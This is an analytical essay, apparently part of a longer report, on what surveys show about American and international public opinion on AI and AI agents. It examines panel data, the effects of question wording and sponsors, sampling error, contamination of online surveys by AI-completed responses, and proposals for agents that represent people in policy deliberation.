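The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has better data on how AI use and opinion are connected, because it surveyed mostly the same Americans twice in 2026. Of the 1,330 people it surveyed in February and March, 1,241 answered again in June and July. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups the summer results by how often respondents had used AI in the past month.

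| View | Never used it | Once to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 10 years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the US over the next 10 years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be good for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
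| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Frequent users were about three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country or for education, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. The difference on regulation could be due to chance, since the groups have margins of error of about 6 to 8 points. If using AI does change people's views, it seems to make them expect more benefits but no less harm.

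The table can't show whether use came before opinion. People who expect little from AI have less reason to try it, and the two waves suggest that some may also have stopped using it. The share of Americans who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent between the waves, while the share who never used it rose from 16 to 21 percent. The gap in opinion between non-users and frequent users also grew. In the spring, 46 percent of non-users and 34 percent of frequent users thought AI would be bad for the country. By summer, the figures were 54 and 29 percent, although opinion in the whole sample had barely moved.

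Dissatisfied users quitting would produce this pattern even if nobody's opinion changed, because non-users as a group would become more negative and the remaining users more positive. However, the gap grew by 13 points with a margin of error of about 14, so this too could be chance.

The moralization research gives firmer evidence that some people's attitudes come before their use of AI, since those who had condemned AI in moral terms later used it less. But users and non-users may differ partly because of what they know, and discussion can reduce that difference. In a 2023 forum on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the two groups generally moved closer to each other's views. Before the forum, for instance, non-users were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive.

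Annenberg could learn more from its existing interviews by comparing people who started using AI between the two waves with people who didn't. An experiment that gave a personal agent to a random half of a sample for three months would be more convincing, because people's enthusiasm for AI wouldn't affect who got one. Any later difference between the two halves in how much autonomy they would allow an agent could then be attributed to having had one.

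### How settled are these views?

Annenberg also reports how closely people's summer answers matched their spring answers. It uses a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to each other.

| Question | Correlation over about four months |
|---|---|
| How often people used AI | 0.66 |
| Whether AI will be good or bad for the US | 0.64 |
| How much people had heard about AI | 0.56 |
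| Support for new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.64 means that people's first answers predict their second fairly well. If opinions followed a bell curve, about 72 percent of people would be in the same half of the sample both times, either the more optimistic half or the more pessimistic one, compared with 50 percent if answers were random. So most people weren't making up an opinion on the spot, but many gave noticeably different answers four months apart.

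Different answers don't always mean a change of mind. Someone who is torn between "somewhat negative" and "equal" may choose one in March and the other in July. If such slips are random, then roughly

correlation = reliability × stability,

where reliability is the share of the differences between people's answers that reflects real differences in opinion, and stability is the correlation between their true opinions in the spring and the summer. If the question is perfectly reliable, the stability of views on AI's impact is 0.64, and many people really changed their minds. If its reliability is 0.7, stability is about 0.91 (0.64 / 0.7), and their views are quite settled.

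Two interviews can't distinguish these possibilities, but a third could, because real changes add up over time and random slips don't. Suppose the correlation between the second and third waves were also 0.64. If every difference were a real change, the correlation between the first and third waves should fall to about 0.41 (0.64 × 0.64). If some differences were random slips and the reliability were 0.7, it should be about 0.58.

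The 0.64 is probably a little too high for the public as a whole. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because it leaves out anyone who answered "not sure" in either wave, and those people are likely to have the least settled views. Still, people's opinions about AI's impact were almost as consistent as their reports of how often they used it, so by that standard the opinions are fairly firm.

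A correlation also does not show whether opinion as a whole has moved. If every American became one step more opposed to data centres, the correlation would still be 1, because nobody's position relative to anyone else would have changed. Between the waves, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share saying the government had done too little on regulation barely changed, rising from 65 to 68 percent.

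Annenberg asked about AI in general, and people's views on agents may be more or less stable than their views on AI as a whole. Someone who has never used an agent may have no fixed opinion on how often it should ask for approval, but could form a very firm one after an agent makes a single bad purchase for them.

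## How much do wording, samples and sponsors change the results?

Five American polls from 2026 all found that a majority of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, ranging from 60 to 71 percent depending on the pollster. Results about agents vary much more. In one commercial survey, 74 percent of consumers trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, but only about one in ten trusted agents to buy things without approval. Sponsors seem to affect results mainly by choosing which questions to ask.

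### One question in five polls

Fox News (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and AP-NORC each asked Americans about the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) did so in early May in a poll for *The Economist*, then asked a new sample a similar question three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). In the table, Pew's wording is exact, and the wording of the other questions comes from the pollsters' summaries.

| Poll | What people judged | Sample |
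|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI in the United States | 1,005 registered voters, random draw from a voter file |
| Pew, February | Whether AI "is advancing" too quickly | 5,119 adults, probability sample |
| YouGov, early May | The pace of AI development | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in sample |
| YouGov, late May | How quickly AI is advancing | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in sample |
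| AP-NORC, September | How quickly AI technology in the U.S. is developing | 2,140 adults, probability sample |

The last column of the next table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 60% | 30% | 6% | about 4% | about 63% |
| Pew | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
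| YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

The two YouGov polls are the best evidence that answer options matter, because they used the same panel. The early May answers add up to 100 percent, so YouGov either gave people no way to say they were unsure or left those people out. In late May about 12 percent had no opinion, and the share saying "too fast" was 6 points lower. A shift in opinion over those three weeks seems a less likely explanation, because the share calling AI's pace about right also fell, and it should have risen if people had become more relaxed about AI. The 6-point drop is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 5 points.

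The near-exact match between Pew's and AP-NORC's results is partly luck. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16 percent chose it, whereas hardly anyone in AP-NORC's poll lacked an opinion. The two polls would reflect the same views only if nearly all of Pew's unsure respondents would say "about right" or "too slow" if pressed. But about half of YouGov's unsure respondents seem to have leaned towards "too fast". So the views probably differed, perhaps because the polls were seven months apart, or because asking about AI in the U.S. reminds people of competition with other countries.

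Pew found that 63 percent of all adults think AI is moving too fast, which is 75 percent of those who have a view. Both ways of calculating the share are legitimate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, like Pew, includes "not sure" answers in its percentages. Comparing Pew's 63 percent with YouGov's 71 percent does not show that opinion hardened in the spring.

Polls with similar totals can also show opposite patterns by age. In early May, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. By September, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or older in AP-NORC's poll, according to Fortune. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 9 points in early May and 22 in September, according to Labow. Opinion may have changed over the summer, but older people who sign up for an online panel may also differ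 from other older people.

Fox News's 60 percent was the lowest of the five figures. The wording may be one reason, because Fox asked about the use of AI, and someone who dislikes AI at work may have no opinion about how fast laboratories develop it. But Fox also polled only registered voters, mostly by telephone with live interviewers, and did so before the other pollsters. Its result is within the margin of error of both Pew's and AP-NORC's, so there may be no real difference between them.

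### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

None of these five results is specifically about agents. In the same February survey, Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Twenty-nine percent mentioned chatbots, 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, and less than half a percent mentioned AI agents. People who know about agents may still think of chatbots first, but a pollster who asks about "AI" and reports the answers as views on agents is mostly reporting views on other kinds of AI.

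When pollsters define AI for respondents, the definition may influence the answers. Before 2026, Pew introduced one of its regular questions by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It has since dropped the explanation, and the share who had heard a lot about AI barely changed, from 47 to 48 percent. However, that question is about awareness, and a definition might matter more for questions about trust or control.

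The Wisconsin researchers' definition went much further, mentioning AI working "without human supervision". Eom and colleagues later used the same three words when they asked whether generative AI can make the right decisions. Repeating them may have raised agreement, but the definition also said that AI "can replace humans for many tasks", which may have alarmed some people and made them disagree more firmly. Its mention of military programs and law enforcement could have made people more likely to say that AI will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Because everyone read the same text, the survey couldn't measure these effects. Giving a random half of the sample a different definition would have made that possible.

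The word "control" is also ambiguous. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in August 2024 how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives, and 59 percent said not too much or none. A person could give that answer because their bank and employer use AI, even if they approve every action their own AI agent takes.

### Does humanlike language change people's views?

Critics worry that describing AI with words like "thinks" and "decides" leads readers to misjudge it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles.

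Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models, which power chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose videos and products for people. For each technology, one group's text used humanlike language and the other's didn't. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

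The researchers measured views on responsibility by describing harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer the wrong opening hours, and asking participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible. They measured fear of losing control by asking how much participants agreed with statements, for example that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI. The effect of humanlike language is the change in answers among participants who read it minus the change among those who read the plain text.

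Hou and colleagues weigh the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how likely the results would be under two hypotheses:

BF₀₁ = P(results | no effect) / P(results | an effect).

A BF₀₁ of 5 means the results are five times as likely if the language has no effect as they are if it has one. BF₀₁ measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control and the responsibility of all three parties. People who read the alarming articles saw AI's impact on society less favourably, and the results were about 147,000 times more likely if there was a real change than if there was none. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, and the same ratio for that result was 37 to 1. So what a text says about AI seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound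 human.

The evidence on control and responsibility is weaker than the combined result suggests. Most of today's agents run on language models, and for language models alone, the results were inconclusive on loss of control and on how responsible the AI and the user were. Even the alarming articles had no clear effect on fear of losing control, so the experiment doesn't show that a single reading session could change that answer. People answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, which may explain part of the fall in confidence in it. The question about society was the same both times.

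Petersen and Almor, by contrast, reported that describing a machine as acting does affect whom people hold responsible. Both findings could be right, because Hou and colleagues varied what people read beforehand and then gave everyone similar scenarios, whereas pollsters choose the wording of the question itself. The experiment by Hou and colleagues is therefore more reassuring about the wording of news articles than about the wording of questionnaires. It doesn't show whether the phrase "its decisions" helped raise the share of Americans, 65 percent, who told the Wisconsin researchers that generative AI should be held responsible.

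### Trusted more than a best friend

Accenture claims that 74 percent of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, and TechRadar put the claim in a headline. The headline leaves out what people would trust the agent to do. Someone could sensibly prefer an agent's advice on what to buy, since a best friend may know nothing about the product.

In the survey, 74 percent of consumers trust an agent more than their friend, but only 9 percent would let one complete a purchase without their approval. If the same people answered both questions, at least 65 percent trust the agent more than their friend but would not let it complete a purchase without their approval (74 + 91 − 100). "Trust" in the first question therefore can't mean a general willingness to delegate. The 74 percent figure is more useful for advertising agents, but the 9 percent figure is better evidence of attitudes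 to autonomy because the question specified an action and who would control it.

In apparent contrast, Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports that 77 percent of 1,050 consumers surveyed in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan prefer human approval before an agent acts. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, commissioned the survey.

The 77 percent figure also doesn't show how often people want to be asked for approval. Only 47 percent want to approve every financial transaction manually, so at least 30 percent of the sample prefer approval before action but not for every payment. They may want to approve a plan once, or only large purchases. A company that read the 77 percent as a demand for constant confirmation could easily annoy many of the people who prefer approval.

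In another question, the answer options could force people to say something they didn't believe. Respondents imagined that an agent had booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Fourteen percent said they would stop using it, 55 percent would keep it for non-financial tasks only, and 31 percent would continue using it for everything "and treat the mistake as user error". Someone who would carry on as before but blame the agent had no suitable answer. The published answers on who should be responsible for a financial mistake also leave out the agent itself and "not sure". They cover only the user, the AI company, the transaction platform and all parties together, and add up to 100 percent.

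Sumsub's influence is easiest to see in another result, where 78% said that a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust. Sumsub would like to sell this kind of service, and the question apparently mentioned no price or loss of privacy. Few people would trust an agent less because it had been verified, so the figure is weak evidence that people would pay for the feature or even look for it.

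The 77 percent is more credible because it is close to the eight in ten in Global Dialogues, which a nonprofit runs. Blackbox classed only 24 of its 1,050 respondents as sceptics. Unless its definition of a sceptic was very strict, the sample leaned towards people who are open to agents, and the 77 percent may understate how much control the general public wants.

Campaigning organisations choose questions too. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey, for example, respondents could support a pause in AI development without giving up any other policy. Neither the institute nor Sumsub made people lie by sponsoring a survey, but both offered respondents something attractive without asking what they would give up to get it.

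### Can an attitude scale measure a trade-off?

Researchers often replace single questions with a scale, which averages a person's answers to several statements. A good scale is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what the researchers say it does. The question about AI's pace could be reliable without being a valid measure of attitudes to agents. Balic's survey of developers has a more basic validity problem, because many answers in its results table don't match the printed questions.

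One kind of reliability is consistency over time, which Annenberg's repeat interviews tested. Another is consistency between statements, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. If the statements have equal variances, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.87, which most researchers would consider good. With twenty such statements it rises to 0.93, although the additional ones may only repeat the same idea. A high alpha shows that people answer the statements consistently, but not that the statements are about the right thing.

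A scale that runs from negative to positive attitudes is particularly bad at detecting trade-offs. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have unintended harmful consequences, and 51.7 percent agreed that it will have unintended valuable outcomes. At least 21 percent therefore agreed with both. If a scale reverses the negative statement and averages the two answers, someone who strongly expects both harm and benefit gets the same middling score as someone who expects neither, even though only the first person has a difficult choice to make about AI.

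Many studies are also imprecise about what they measure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, the review of 251 studies, notes that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although they mean different things. The papers used "trust" more than 100 times on average, but only about a tenth specifically studied it. Of the 251 studies, 39 percent were about AI in general. Accenture's results show why it matters to separate trust from acceptance, since most respondents apparently trusted agents in some sense without accepting that an agent could buy things alone.

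A scale for agents would need separate statements about what an agent may do, when it should ask and who can overrule it. Researchers would then have to check the scale against people's behaviour. If people who score high on wanting control turn off approvals as often as everyone else, or won't pay $60 more for a flight they can approve, the scale measures something other than the value they place on control.

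### What each kind of sample can support

Pollsters publish margins of error, but they don't all calculate them the same way. Weighting a sample to match the population makes estimates less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others'. A pollster can include this loss in the margin or leave it out. If M is the published margin as a proportion, the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of

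n = 0.96 / M².

The early May poll (Economist/YouGov, 2026) and the later one (Economist/YouGov, 2026) each have a margin of error of 3.5 points. The AI Policy Institute's poll has a margin of 4.2 points after weighting, which took into account whether respondents passed attention checks (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
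| Pew | 5,119 | 1.6 points | about 3,750 |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 | 2.9 points | about 1,140 |
| YouGov, late May | 1,604 | 3.5 points | about 780 |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 | 4.2 points | about 540 |
| Fox News | 1,005 | 3 points | about 1,070 |

The Fox poll's 3-point margin of error seems to imply an effective sample larger than the number of respondents, which is impossible for a weighted sample of this kind. The margin must therefore leave out the effect of weighting. AP-NORC's poll is thus more precise than Fox's, even though its 2.9-point margin is nearly the same.

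For an opt-in sample, even a carefully calculated margin covers only part of the possible error. YouGov's polls for *The Economist* use its opt-in panel, according to YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026). Weighting can give such a panel the right mix of ages and education levels, but the people in it may still differ from others of the same age and education. Roughly,

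(typical error)² = bias² + (sampling error)²,

and only the second part shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose volunteers are 5 points more favourable to agents than the public. A survey of 10,000 volunteers has a sampling error of half a point and a typical error of about 5 points. A true random sample of 1,000 people has a typical error of about 1.6. Probability samples have some bias too, because many of the people whom pollsters invite never take part.

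The kind of sample seems to have made little difference to answers about the pace of AI. YouGov's late May result, which came from volunteers, was within 2 points of Pew's and AP-NORC's, while changing the question moved YouGov's figure by 6 points. The sample may matter more for questions about using agents, because people who sign up for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't. In an extreme case, YouGov used an AI to interview more than 1,100 adults about their attitudes to AI, all of whom had agreed to chat with one. YouGov says the results aren't nationally representative.

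Estimating what share of adults would let an agent spend money requires a probability sample, or at least a comparison with one. Opt-in samples are much better suited to experiments. Hou and colleagues assigned volunteers to different texts at random, so any bias in who volunteered was about the same in every group and largely cancelled out when the groups were compared. The hiring experiment with job seekers had the same advantage. It gives strong evidence that having a human decide made a system more popular with those job seekers, but the size of the effect could differ in the wider population.

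### When an AI fills in the questionnaire

Some answers in an opt-in sample may come from AI agents, since online surveys pay small amounts and an agent can complete them on someone's behalf. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026) had each of nine agent setups complete a survey about AI 40 times, and compared their answers with those of 3,242 Americans. Every setup failed at least one check for automated answers, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' open-ended answers differed from people's much more than their ratings did.

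Cost used to discourage this kind of cheating, but some of the setups cost only a few cents per survey or just the electricity to run them, while the human participants received £0.75 each. Rilla and colleagues cite estimates that agents so far produce few of the responses on most platforms, but argue that those estimates are a poor guide to the future. They collected the agents' answers in January and February 2026, so newer agents may write more convincingly.

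The damage depends on how common an answer is among real people. If a proportion f of the respondents are agents,

published share = (1 − f) × people's share + f × agents' share.

Suppose AI agents complete 5 percent of a survey's responses. If 80 percent of people want agents to ask first and these agents all give that answer too, the published figure is 81 percent, which is close to the true one. If only 3 percent of people would let an agent act entirely alone and these agents all choose that answer, the published figure is nearly 8 percent. Responses from agents therefore create the most uncertainty about the small groups who appear to delegate the most, such as the 11 percent who told EY that AI carries out their banking tasks.

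Probability panels are safer because people can join only by invitation, so nobody can open a hundred accounts. But a member could still ask an agent to fill in the questionnaire. If enthusiastic users of agents do this more than others, surveys will miss the real opinions of the people who know agents best.

### Agents that represent people openly

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting AI agents speak for people who know the agents are doing so. Each agent interviews a person about an AI policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. People could contribute to many more decisions this way than they have time to discuss themselves. The paper comes from researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, an AI company.

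In the researchers' first test, agents representing simulated people wrote policy statements together. The agents agreed as soon as the rules allowed, because almost any general statement satisfied everyone. They disagreed only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Pollsters face the same problem when they ask people whether humans should stay in control of AI.

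The budget also made it possible to measure how much influence each person had. Similarity between a person's preferred budget and the group's final one is

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |person's share − group's share|.

In 5,947 simulated discussions about how to split money, people got closer to the split they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if their agent spoke later or ran on a particular company's model. A group's decision would then partly reflect who was best at instructing an agent, or who could afford the best one. A similarity score measures how close each person got. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 30, 30, 25 and 15, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

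In an experiment with 746 people, participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy, but most preferred to take part themselves. Representation by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. Taking part directly meant talking to four AI agents rather than to other people, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with an ordinary public meeting or a deliberative poll.

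People also changed their views more when they took part themselves. An agent that reports someone's current views can't easily show how those views might have changed if the person had joined the discussion. These results fit Anthis and colleagues' recommendation to use agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

### What a question about control has to specify

A pollster who wants to measure how much people value control over an agent should specify these points in the question. The examples use the trip to Washington.

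- What the agent can do: it searches for flights and pays with your card.
- When you can step in: it asks you before it pays, or it pays first and you have a day to cancel.
- How well it does the job: 95 times out of 100, it finds the cheapest flight that meets your requirements.
- What keeping control costs: if it has to ask first, the fare is $60 higher on average.
- Who bears the loss from a mistake: you pay for the wrong ticket.
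- Answers that don't overlap: let it book, have it ask first, book the flight yourself, or not sure.
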